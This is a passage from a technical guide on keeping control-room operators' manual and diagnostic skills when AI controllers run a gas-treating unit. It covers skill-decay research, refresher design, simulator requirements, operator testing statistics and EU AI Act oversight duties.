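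Some faults will be too fast or too obscure for operators to handle in time, whatever the alert level. For these faults, the site should set the operator's failure probability to 1 in its layer of protection analysis. In the earlier example, this cuts the expected interval between harmful events from 1,000 years to 100, and the site has to make up the factor of ten with other protection, such as a more reliable safety instrumented system or a second automatic protection. The operator should still get the alarm and try to prevent the harm, but the unit has to be safe enough even if the attempt fails.

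## Keeping manual and diagnostic skill when AI does the routine work

A time budget assumes that the operator can still do each step. The gas-treating operator might diagnose the feed fault in three minutes just after training but need ten a year later, because the learned controller has handled every ordinary disturbance in between.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation erodes operators' skills in process plants, decades before machine-learning controllers reached them. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But automating the routine work removes the operator's practice for taking over. Takeovers are also harder than routine work because the process is probably misbehaving and needs unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems,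 which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

The first operators of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that such plants relied on skills later operators would not have. Ten years from now, the gas-treating unit may have operators who have never spent a whole shift choosing the steam setpoint themselves. A refresher can't restore a skill they never learned, so they would need full initial training in running the unit without AI.

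### Lost skill and lost awareness

An operator who takes over badly may have lost the skill, or may not know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge explained that operators running a process by hand keep predictions and recent decisions in mind, as well as readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the gas-treating budget, the 2.5 ppm alert leaves 7 minutes for diagnosis, so even a highly skilled operator who hasn't been following the unit would have to decide with incomplete knowledge of its state.

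Loss of awareness and loss of skill need different remedies. Operators need the hourly scan and a good handover to know the state of this morning's solvent, even if they trained on the simulator last month. They also need simulator practice to stay able to bring the gas back to 2 ppm, which scans and handovers don't teach. An instructor can find out which loss is affecting a struggling trainee by giving them half an hour with the trends before repeating the exercise. If the trainee then handles the fault well, the problem was probably awareness.

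Skill also has two parts that may fade at different rates. Hand control means moving a valve or setpoint so that the process settles where the operator wants it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators did this smoothly with very few moves, while inexperienced ones made the process swing around its target. The judgement of how far and when to move fades without use, so a former expert may start an oscillation and be unable to tell whether the plant or the last adjustment caused it. This mistake is easy to make on the gas-treating unit, where an operator who sees no response ten minutes after adding steam may add more.

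Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge of the process, which people recall more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge argued that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so a yearly lecture on solvent chemistry is a poor substitute for practice in finding faults.

### What pilots and students kept

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers scored how well they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude.

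Hand-flying skills held up well, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. Flying that way during the arrival, the pilots left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flying conditions.

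The pilots did worse at the thinking that flying without automation requires than at hand-flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and work out each next step themselves, which none of them practised. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, whereas their altitude errors in the hand-flying tests averaged under 1,000 feet. A pilot who misses by that much has probably lost track of the plan rather than steered badly. The pilots also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the researchers disabled the automatic warnings.

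About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This may be because following what the automation does helps preserve skill, but it may also be because pilots who were already weaker found the automation harder to follow.

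The researchers tested each pilot in a single day and had no earlier scores, so the results show which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. They also show that regular flying is not enough to keep these skills strong, since the pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and still struggled with tasks the computer normally did for them.

Manzey and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in the Berlin experiment with 56 students. Everyone managed the simulated life-support system without help for 40 minutes. Most then had an automated aid for two hours, after which everyone worked without help again. The students who had used an aid diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed actions also became better at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those whose aid had carried out the actions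 became slightly worse.

This second result is fairly weak, because the researchers pooled two groups to make the comparison and the difference was only just statistically significant. Two hours is too short for much skill to fade, so it is more likely that the students with the most automated aid missed practice that the others got. That would be a problem for a new operator who learns the gas-treating unit with the controller always on.

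In both studies, people did best at the skills they had kept practising, so the results agree more than they seem to. The students had to check every diagnosis, so they kept practising diagnosis even when they used the aid. Most of the pilots sometimes flew by hand but never navigated the old way.

Hand control may also last longer once people have learned it thoroughly. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who retested pilots after four months without flying. The pilots' steering and instrument scanning had held up well, but their recall of procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly. This is less reassuring for a process plant than for an airline, because an operator who changes the steam now and judges the result half an hour later has to plan and predict. That is closer to the pilots' navigation than to their steering.

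### Worse detection after AI arrived

The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

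The true fall in detection could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to figures reported by HMP Global Learning Network. The comparison covered 795 procedures before and 648 after. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced the AI, and busier doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their ability but got used to waiting for the software to mark something. A reminder to search actively might fix that habit, whereas lost ability would need practice.

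A plant can measure its operators' skill the same way, even though the cause of the clinics' decline is uncertain. The researchers found the decline only because they looked separately at work done without AI. If a refinery records only how well the unit runs with its controller on, its operators could lose a fifth of their ability to find faults without anyone noticing.

### Which refresher suits which task

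*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviews 58 studies of how people lose complex skills. Skills fade fastest for tasks that have many steps in a required order and are done under time pressure. Even a small refresher helps, but none of the methods studied stops the loss completely. Experience also slows the loss but doesn't prevent it.

Psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum compared refreshers directly, using a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start it up and analysed the results of 226. Each student learned one of three versions of the task:

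- **Fixed order:** 13 steps, always the same.
- **Branching:** the same 13 steps, followed by steps that depended on a temperature.
- **Parallel:** the 13 steps, plus a short second procedure whenever a tank became too full or too empty.

A week after a two-hour training session, three groups of students got a refresher of about 30 minutes, and the rest got none. The practice group started up the plant four times with the manual at hand. The skill-test group had one attempt without help, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it. The rehearsal group did exercises without the simulator, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a written procedure.

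A week later, everyone started up the plant from memory. The table shows the percentage of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt, and how many litres of purified gas they produced.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Branching | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26%, 207 L | 35%, 106 L | 35%, 294 L |
| Skill test | 39%, 135 L | 60%, 160 L | 48%, 159 L |
| Rehearsal | 42%, 113 L | 60%, 1 L | 43%, 157 L |
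| None | 53%, 83 L | 67%, 19 L | 64%, 44 L |

Two weeks earlier, the students who got no refresher had averaged 337, 396 and 490 litres on the three tasks. Those figures come from each student's best of four runs, so comparing them with a single later attempt exaggerates the loss. The drop is still striking for a procedure that everyone had recently learned to do without help.

The practice group made the fewest mistakes on every task, and its lead over the skill-test group was statistically significant when Frank and Kluge combined all three tasks. It also clearly produced the most gas on the parallel task, perhaps because people can learn to divide their attention only by doing both jobs at once. On the branching task, the skill-test group produced much more gas than the rehearsal group, but its lead over the practice group could be due to chance. However, the practice group had four attempts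 with a manual, while the skill-test group had one attempt without a manual, so the experiment can't show whether practice is a better kind of refresher or the students simply got more of it.

Two earlier experiments from the same research programme, with 68 participants each, help to place rehearsal. Practice and hands-on demonstrations preserved the skill of starting up the plant. Rehearsal and written tests preserved knowledge of the procedure, but skill declined moderately. For the gas-treating unit, the results suggest these choices:

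| Task | Example | Refresher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Disconnecting the controller and entering the fallback setpoints | Practice or a skill test |
| Branching | Choosing an override according to whether the analysers agree | Practice, with an occasional skill test |
| Parallel | Cutting the feed while watching the pipeline analyser | Practice |
| Facts | Limits, delays and fallback setpoints | Rehearsal or a short quiz |

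A real takeover is also stressful. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, trained 76 engineering students on the fixed-order task and gave about half of them a practice refresher a week later. Two weeks after the training, some students had to do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats. The others did similar tasks without an audience. All the students then started up the plant.

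On the first attempt, students who had practised produced about 265 litres of gas, and the others about 140. Stress did not significantly change how much they produced, but it did affect a side task in which they had to remember to record a tank level three times. Among those who had practised, the unstressed students made all three records and the stressed students averaged 2.4. Among those who had not, the unstressed students averaged 2.1 and the stressed students 1.6. The refresher therefore raised performance but did not protect students from the effect of stress. In a control room, an operator under stress might similarly restore the steam correctly but forget to check the feed.

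The groups' gas production no longer differed significantly by the third attempt. Relearning is therefore quick, which helps a site that can rehearse before a planned shutdown but not an operator whose first attempt is the real emergency. The stress also came before the task, so stress during a real upset might do more harm.

Evidence from the chemical industry is newer and more limited. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports two field studies. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people took part in three game-like sessions at work to refresh teamwork skills. The 2022 review found that teams lose coordination beyond what their members forget individually, but it found no studies of refresher training for teams doing complex tasks. The teamwork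 sessions showed promise, but both studies were too small to establish how much such training helps.

No one can derive a refresher interval for a refinery from these results. The Bochum experiments followed students for two weeks. The gaps in the 2022 review's experiments ranged up to three years but averaged 17 weeks. Starting with quarterly practice and lengthening the interval only when operators' scores hold up is easier to justify than assuming a year is safe. The schedule should also keep the easy tasks, because in one project in the review, the simplest skill, with which operators had the most experience, declined the most despite practice.

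### How much skill to hold in reserve

A plant can sensibly cut practice because its AI has become more reliable. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built an economic model of this choice, in which an automated checker and human staff both look for errors. Staff lose some skill in every period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The more evidence the checker supplies, the less an extra unit of human skill improves detection while the checker works. An organisation that minimises its total expected cost therefore buys less human skill when it gets a better checker, and has less of that skill available when the checker fails.

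The table shows the model's results for three checkers after each has worked for a long time. Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so none of the figures comes from a real organisation.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
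| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long run of working periods and failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During failures alone, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The long-run average is a reasonable guide if an error only wastes steam. If a missed fault could release hydrogen sulphide, the plant should also set a minimum catch rate during failures. In the model, requiring people to catch at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

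Accepting more false alarms for a while is an easier way to catch more errors. If staff with the strongest checker let their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% when the checker fails, they immediately catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. The gas-treating operators could similarly switch to the fallback on weaker signs of trouble whenever a monitor is out of service.

Two of the model's assumptions matter in a control room. The first is that human skill also improves detection while the checker works, which is true only if the operator actually does the hourly scan. The second is that people know when the checker has failed. A learned controller following a frozen analyser gives no warning, so errors can go uncaught before anyone starts to draw on the reserve.

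Training that begins after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If *K* is the skill required, *q* the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* the number of periods before new training takes effect, then

starting skill ≥ *K* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

In Gan and Gan's example, the required skill is 1, skill falls by 10% per period (*q* = 0.9), and help arrives after four periods. The staff have to make four decisions before then. They make the first immediately, so skill shrinks only three times and has to start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372.

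| Decision | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Staff who only just meet the requirement on the day of the failure fall below it by the second decision. If help took eight periods, staff would have to start at 2.09. If the loss were 5% per period and help took four, 1.17 would be enough. These figures are illustrative too. The unit of skill comes from the statistics of detection tests, so 1.372 does not mean 37% more operators or 37% more faults found.

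Suppose the gas-treating site has to withdraw its diagnostic aid because the vendor has found a defect, and a course in unaided diagnosis takes four months to arrange. The calculation applies fairly well here because faults are rare, so operators get little practice in the meantime. It applies much less to hand control, because if the learned controller is off for four months, operators run the unit without it every day and their skill should grow. The site also needs a smaller reserve if it can shut down safely or if trained people are due to arrive sooner.

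How much manual skill operators need also depends on the fallback. The gas-treating unit's fallback takes little skill while the feed is steady. Conventional control could not fully handle the ENEOS column, so at a unit like that, hand control is a large part of the fallback, and the site has to maintain operators' skill at it as carefully as it maintains safety equipment.

### Minimum practice rules

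Some regulators don't leave this to each employer. The table compares two US rules, as Gan and Gan summarise them.

| | Nuclear reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| If they fall short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to duty | They may not serve on airline flights |
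| What the count can miss | How much the operator did without automation | Navigation and recognising failures |

Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. In a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. But such a rule maintains only the skills it requires people to practise. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study flew often and were still weak at navigating without the computer. Similarly, an operator could spend 56 hours on shift in a quarter only watching a learned controller.

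The nuclear rules partly deal with this because they also require an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. That seems the better model for a plant with AI, since it covers the rare events that don't come up in routine shifts.

Advice to practise manual control is even weaker when nobody records whether people follow it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand. A plant can easily avoid this problem because its control system already records each controller's mode. Software could add up the hours each operator has run the unit with the learned controller off.

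The chemical industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping, according to Vogel and colleagues, so each site has to set its own minimum. For the gas-treating unit, a reasonable start would be for each operator to run a session without the learned controller every month and make several unaided diagnoses every quarter. Anyone who falls short should do a supervised session before working alone, as reactor operators must.

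### Running the unit by hand on purpose

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and providing simulator practice where that idea is "laughable". Compared with a simulator, practice on the real plant exposes operators to its true delays and noise, gives them a better feel for how the unit is behaving that day, and shows them whether the fallback still works. The drawback is that mistakes affect a real plant, which may contain poisonous gas.

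Four hours is a sensible length for a manual session on the gas-treating unit. The gas begins to respond about 30 minutes after a steam change, so an operator can see the effect of about seven changes, whereas a half-hour session would end just as the first took effect. The operator should also choose the setpoints, because entering the fallback values from the console card and leaving them there gives hardly any practice in control.

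Suppose five operators each do one session a month, which makes 60 a year. Running without the learned controller uses about 1.5 t/h more steam, or 6 tonnes a session. At $30 a tonne, that costs $10,800 a year. Suppose also that one session in 1,000 leads to an upset costing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $60,000 a year. On the other side, the unit needs two real takeovers a year, a mishandled one costs $1,000,000, and practice cuts the chance of mishandling from 20% to 10%:

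yearly benefit = 2 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

yearly cost = $10,800 + $60,000 = $70,800

With these invented numbers, the sessions are worthwhile unless more than about one in 320 of them causes an upset. The cost of steam hardly affects this result, which depends mainly on how risky a session is and how much it improves operators' handling of a real takeover. No study has measured either for a plant run by a learned controller. If practice cut the chance of mishandling only from 20% to 19%, the benefit would be $20,000 and the sessions would do more harm than good.

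Making a session safer is easier than making it more useful. The site should hold sessions only when the feed is steady and inside the operating envelope, the two analysers agree, and nobody is working on the unit. A second operator should watch the pipeline analyser and end the session if it reaches 2.6 ppm. The operator then cuts the feed and enters the setpoints from the card. Alarms, interlocks and the safety instrumented system stay in service throughout.

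These precautions also limit the operator's practice to calm days. Real takeovers tend to happen during upsets, so operators have to practise those in a simulator. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions needed a highly realistic one. The 2022 review similarly found that making trainees think as they would in the plant matters more than making the equipment look real. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so some exercises should make trainees reason from general rules instead of matching a fault to a known response.

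Operators can practise diagnosis on shift at almost no risk. When the advisory aid reports a problem that isn't urgent, the screen can hold back the aid's diagnosis for five minutes while the operator writes one down. The operator then compares the two and checks any disagreement against the readings. This preserves the kind of work that the Berlin students kept doing when they had an aid. Urgent diagnoses should appear immediately.

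Some sites may find that operators already practise manual control on their own. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Scheduled sessions are safer because the site can choose the conditions and keep a record. On any unit where a mistake could bring the process to a dangerous limit before the second operator could correct it, operators should practise only in a simulator.

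## Building the training programme and testing operators

Manual sessions and refreshers maintain skills an operator already has. A site also needs a course to teach those skills and a test to find out whether the operator has learned them. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, a talk on control-room training, points out that training is not itself a safety barrier. The barrier is what operators can do afterwards, so a site should judge its course by their performance and not by how many people completed it.

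### From task list to sign-off

Course designers begin with a task analysis, which lists everything the operator has to do with each AI system. Kluge recommends rating tasks by difficulty, importance and frequency to decide which situations to train. The table applies this to four tasks in the gas-treating unit.

| Task | Difficulty | Importance | Frequency | Where to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
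| Read the controller's mode | Low | High | Every shift | On shift |
| Enter the fallback setpoints | Low | High | Rare | Short, repeated drills |
| Recognise a frozen analyser | High | High | Rare | Simulator |
| Judge whether an odd move is sound | High | Medium | Weekly | Simulator, then on shift |

Console instruction comes next, at the real screens with the console card to hand. Kluge argues that operators need to understand the aims of model-predictive control because they must judge its proposals before accepting them. The same is true of a learned controller. Instructors can again ask trainees to predict the controller's next move. A trainee who answers "steam up, because the feed is sourer" has understood the controller's inputs and objective.

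Simulator sessions go from easy to hard. In Kluge's scheme, trainees start with routine operation, move on to rare situations that have a procedure, and finish with ambiguous ones that leave little time. For beginners, the simulator can block actions with serious consequences. The instructor briefs trainees as if handing over a shift, which gives the instructor a natural opportunity to leave out a detail, such as the fact that the controller is only advising. In the debriefing, the instructor and trainees go over the signs on the screen, the trainees' actions, and similarities to earlier cases.

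On supervised shifts, trainees get used to the real plant's noise and interruptions, but they probably won't see the AI controller fail. If the controller develops a fault on average once every 2,000 hours, the chance of one during six 12-hour shifts is about 3.5%. A supervisor who approves a trainee after six quiet shifts knows only that the trainee can watch a working controller. Supervisors can learn more by asking questions during the shifts, such as which reading would make the trainee switch the controller off immediately.

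The sign-off should name the AI system and its version, and it should depend on test results. Ideally, someone other than the trainee's instructor decides whether to grant it. Once signed off, the operator joins the site's refresher schedule.

How much retraining a model update requires depends on what changed. If engineers only corrected a display, a notice is enough. If the model has a new weakness, operators also need simulator practice. If the controller's objective, inputs or authority changed, for example because it now sets the feed as well as the steam, operators should repeat the console instruction and the test. The site should delay the update until it has enough retrained operators for every shift, because otherwise somebody will have to supervise the new version without having practised with it.

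### What the simulator must reproduce

Kluge distinguishes four kinds of fidelity. A simulator has physical fidelity if its equipment, screens and procedures match the control room's, and action fidelity if trainees behave as they would at work. An exercise has psychological fidelity if it prompts the mental processes that matter in the real job, and cognitive fidelity if it makes similar demands on thinking. An exact copy of the control room can still lack cognitive fidelity. For example, if the simulated outlet analyser always shows the true gas composition, trainees never have a reason to compare it with the pipeline analyser.

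For the gas-treating unit, the simulator needs at least:

- the deployed version of the learned controller, with the same limits and five-minute cycle;
- the 30-minute delay and realistic sensor noise;
- separate values for the true gas composition and for each analyser, so that one analyser can freeze while the other keeps working;
- the feed controller, which reads the same outlet analyser;
- the DCS's real behaviour when control passes, including which setpoint each loop keeps.

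Engineers can check the simulator's copy of the controller by feeding it a week of plant records and comparing its output setpoints with the real controller's from that week. A mismatch suggests that the copy is an old version or has different settings.

The controller may also have learned its policy in the same simulator that the site uses to train operators, in which case it will probably perform better there than on the real unit. Instructors should therefore alter the simulated plant, for example by lengthening the delay to 40 minutes or weakening the solvent, so that trainees see how the controller behaves in conditions that differ from those it learned in. To represent an undiscovered fault in the policy, instructors can replace some of the controller's moves with scripted bad ones.

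A language-model assistant's behaviour is harder to reproduce because it may answer the same question differently each time. Recorded answers give every trainee the same test. Trainees also need live sessions with the current version to learn how to question it.

Companies are also developing AI tools for training simulators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced a collaboration in October 2026. Their planned tools will let instructors describe a scenario in ordinary language, and will produce performance summaries and quizzes that adapt to the trainee. This could make varied exercises much cheaper. Instructors should still run each scenario first to confirm that it contains the evidence a trainee needs. They should also take scores from the simulator's log, because a written summary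 may not mention that the trainee skipped a check.

A site without a full simulator can replay recorded screens. This lets trainees practise recognising faults, but not overriding the controller, because a recording doesn't respond to their actions.

### A sample programme for the gas-treating unit

This 110-hour programme is an invented example, designed for operators who can already run the unit without AI. A site should treat the hours as a starting point and adjust them once it has test results.

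| Stage | Hours | Content | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console instruction | 6 | Console card, predicting the controller's moves, handover | Reads the mode and inputs from the live screen and recalls the fallback setpoints, without error |
| Override drills | 6 | All five overrides, running on the fallback, switching back | Three correct disconnections in a row, confirming both loops each time |
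| Mixed exercises | 10 | 50 short cases with feedback, 10 of them with seeded failures | None (practice only) |
| Full-length scenarios | 8 | Two alone, two with the crew | Keeps the gas below 4 ppm in the last two |
| Supervised shifts | 72 | Six 12-hour shifts, including a four-hour manual session | Completes every hourly scan and can explain each decision |
| Sign-off test | 8 | 50 new short cases and four scenarios | Described below |

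Each short case presents a live screen and eight hours of trends. The operator has to decide whether to override the AI, and explain why. In the test, the cases take about six minutes each, and the remaining three hours go to these scenarios:

| Scenario | Correct response | Time limit | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlet analyser freezes at 2.0 ppm, 40 minutes before the next scan | Compare the analysers, cut the feed, disconnect both learned controllers, enter the fallback setpoints | 50 minutes from the freeze | Pipeline analyser stays below 3 ppm |
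| A faulty meter makes the feed controller send too much gas, during an alarm flood | Disconnect the feed controller and cut the feed | 9 minutes from the 2.5 ppm alert | Gas stays below 4 ppm |
| The feed becomes cleaner and the controller cuts steam | Compare the analysers and leave the controller on | By the next scan | No override |
| The advisory aid blames a fouled exchanger, but the solvent has degraded | Read the solvent temperature and laboratory result, and reject the diagnosis | 15 minutes | No needless cleaning |

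The nine-minute limit comes from the time budget, after subtracting the delays in the analyser and the process.

Operators have to pass all four scenarios. Anyone who fails one practises that task and then takes a different version of the scenario. In the short cases, an operator who misses more than 3 of the 10 failures, or overrides the AI in more than 8 of the 40 sound cases, needs further practice before working alone.

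### What to measure

Attendance records don't measure what trainees learned. Their confidence is also a poor guide. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, people with an AI aid scored lower on awareness but didn't rate themselves lower. Five measures used together are more informative, because each has a weakness that another makes up for.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
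| Detection | Seeded failures caught in time ÷ all seeded failures | Someone who always overrides scores 100% |
| False alarms | Sound cases overridden ÷ all sound cases | Someone who never overrides scores a perfect 0% |
| Checks before accepting advice | Relevant readings opened ÷ relevant readings | People can open a reading without taking it in |
| Time to a correct override | Time from the start of the fault until every affected loop is on the fallback | People who never override drop out of the average |
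| Plant state afterwards | Highest gas reading, alarms, shutdowns | A forgiving scenario hides mistakes |

Simulator logs can supply most of this. In their tank-pressure scenario, Amazu and colleagues measured how long it took from the start of the fault for the participant to switch the valve to manual, for the participant to finish adjusting it, and for the alarm to clear. They also ranked the consequences from 1 (safe) to 5 (the tank implodes), with a shutdown at 4. The ranking is useful because someone can act quickly and still make things worse.

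Their overall performance grade would not work well as a pass criterion. For the two tank scenarios, they graded a recovery as poor if it took longer than the group's median time. Half of any group is therefore graded poor, however good its members are, and the best members of a weak group are graded optimal. A qualification test needs fixed limits, preferably based on the time budget.

Counts of operators' actions are also hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can mean an operator hasn't identified the critical one. But in their alarm-flood scenario, the group with ranked alarms acknowledged and silenced more alarms than the unranked group and made fewer errors. Marking operators down for every extra click would therefore have given the group with fewer errors a lower score.

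A plant's control system also records operators' manual actions, although companies rarely analyse the records, according to Amazu and colleagues. If a site calculates the same times for real overrides, it can check whether operators are slower on shift than in the simulator.

### Separating skill from caution

Suppose trainee A catches 9 of 10 seeded failures but also overrides 16 of 40 sound cases. Trainee B catches only 7 failures and overrides 2 sound cases. A has the better detection rate, but may simply be quicker to switch things off. Gan and Gan recommend the sensitivity index, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones:

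*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of failures that the operator catches. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645, so an operator who detects 50% of failures with 5% false alarms has a *d*′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Detecting 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a *d*′ of 2.926. An operator who guesses has a *d*′ of 0, however often they override.

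Trainee A's *d*′ is about 1.53 and B's about 2.17. If B accepted as many false alarms as A, B would catch about 97% of the failures. A therefore needs training in reading the evidence, whereas B already reads it well and mainly needs to learn to act on weaker signs, at least on a unit where a needless override has only minor consequences.

The required *d*′ also depends on how many false alarms the site will tolerate. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, an operator can reach 90% detection with a *d*′ of 2.12. Perfect scores need an adjustment because *z*(100%) is infinite. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of abnormal cases and the total number of normal cases.

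The index can also show whether operators make good use of a monitor. If the operator and the monitor contribute independent evidence, and the operator uses all of it, the squares of their *d*′ values add up. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff score 1.645 unaided and 2.993 with an automated checker, so the checker contributes

2.993² − 1.645² = 6.25

This equals the square of the checker's own *d*′ of 2.5, or 6.25. If the gas-treating operators work with a monitor that also has a *d*′ of 2.5, but together they reach only 2.6, the monitor contributes about 4.1 instead of 6.25. The shortfall could arise because both rely on the same evidence, or because operators defer to the monitor instead of adding what they know. The comparison works only for a monitor that displays a graded score, since a simple alert discards information. Retesting the monitor on recent cases can also reveal that it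 has got worse.

### How many cases a test needs

A *d*′ from a few cases is very uncertain. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and φ the height of the bell curve, the usual approximation for its standard error is

SE² = *H*(1 − *H*) / (*n*₁·φ(*z*(*H*))²) + *F*(1 − *F*) / (*n*₂·φ(*z*(*F*))²)

where *n*₁ is the number of faulty cases and *n*₂ the number of sound ones. With 100 of each, 50% detection and 5% false alarms, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.045, so the standard error is about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because false alarms are rare. Raising their number to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

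In the sample programme's test, each operator gets 10 faulty and 40 sound cases, which gives a standard error of about 0.52. If an operator scores 1.645, their true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.7. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator in that range would catch between about 15% and 85% of failures.

Raising the pass mark fails more competent operators but passes fewer weak ones. If operators must catch at least 9 of 10 failures, the test fails 26% of those with a true detection rate of 90% and passes 15% of those with a rate of 70%. With the sample programme's pass mark of 7, it fails 1% of operators with a 90% rate and 83% of those with a 50% rate. A low mark is therefore a reasonable way to find people who urgently need more practice, but passing is weak evidence of competence.

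An operator would have to catch 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of failures. If one case in five is faulty, that takes about 145 cases. The sample programme's four scenarios are still worthwhile because they can expose a specific mistake, such as forgetting the feed controller, but a site can't establish whether someone is competent from a few simulator runs.

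### Pooled results and crew tests

Pooling operators' results measures the programme as a whole more precisely. If five operators each take the 50-case test twice, with new cases the second time, the site has results for 100 faulty and 400 sound cases. It can then also check whether operators fail no more than one time in ten, the rate engineers often assume. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the operators together may miss at most 4 of the 100 faulty cases.

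Pooled results can hide one operator's poor performance. If four operators catch 95% of failures and the fifth catches 30%, the average is 82%. Results from the same operator also tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. The test covers only the kinds of failure that instructors thought to include.

Gradual skill fade is harder to measure than a large shortfall. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 90% one, but can't detect the skill their example organisation would lose in one period. They suggest longer intervals between tests, more cases, or pooling results across people. They also warn that random error in the scores makes skill appear to fade faster than it does. Analysts can correct for this by splitting each test in half and using one half to adjust for the errors in the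 other.

Crews need their own tests, because five people who each pass alone may still fail to share what they know. Kluge recommends training intact crews so that members can practise coordinating. In the gas-treating unit, the instructor could give the aid's wrong diagnosis to the console operator and the contradicting laboratory result to a colleague. The crew passes if the result reaches the console operator in time to prevent the wrong decision. Crew tests are a good way to find weak communication, but they give poor estimates of detection rates because each run counts as one case, however many people take part.

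### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The gas-treating controller would probably not meet the last requirement if its stop button left the steam at the controller's last bad setpoint.

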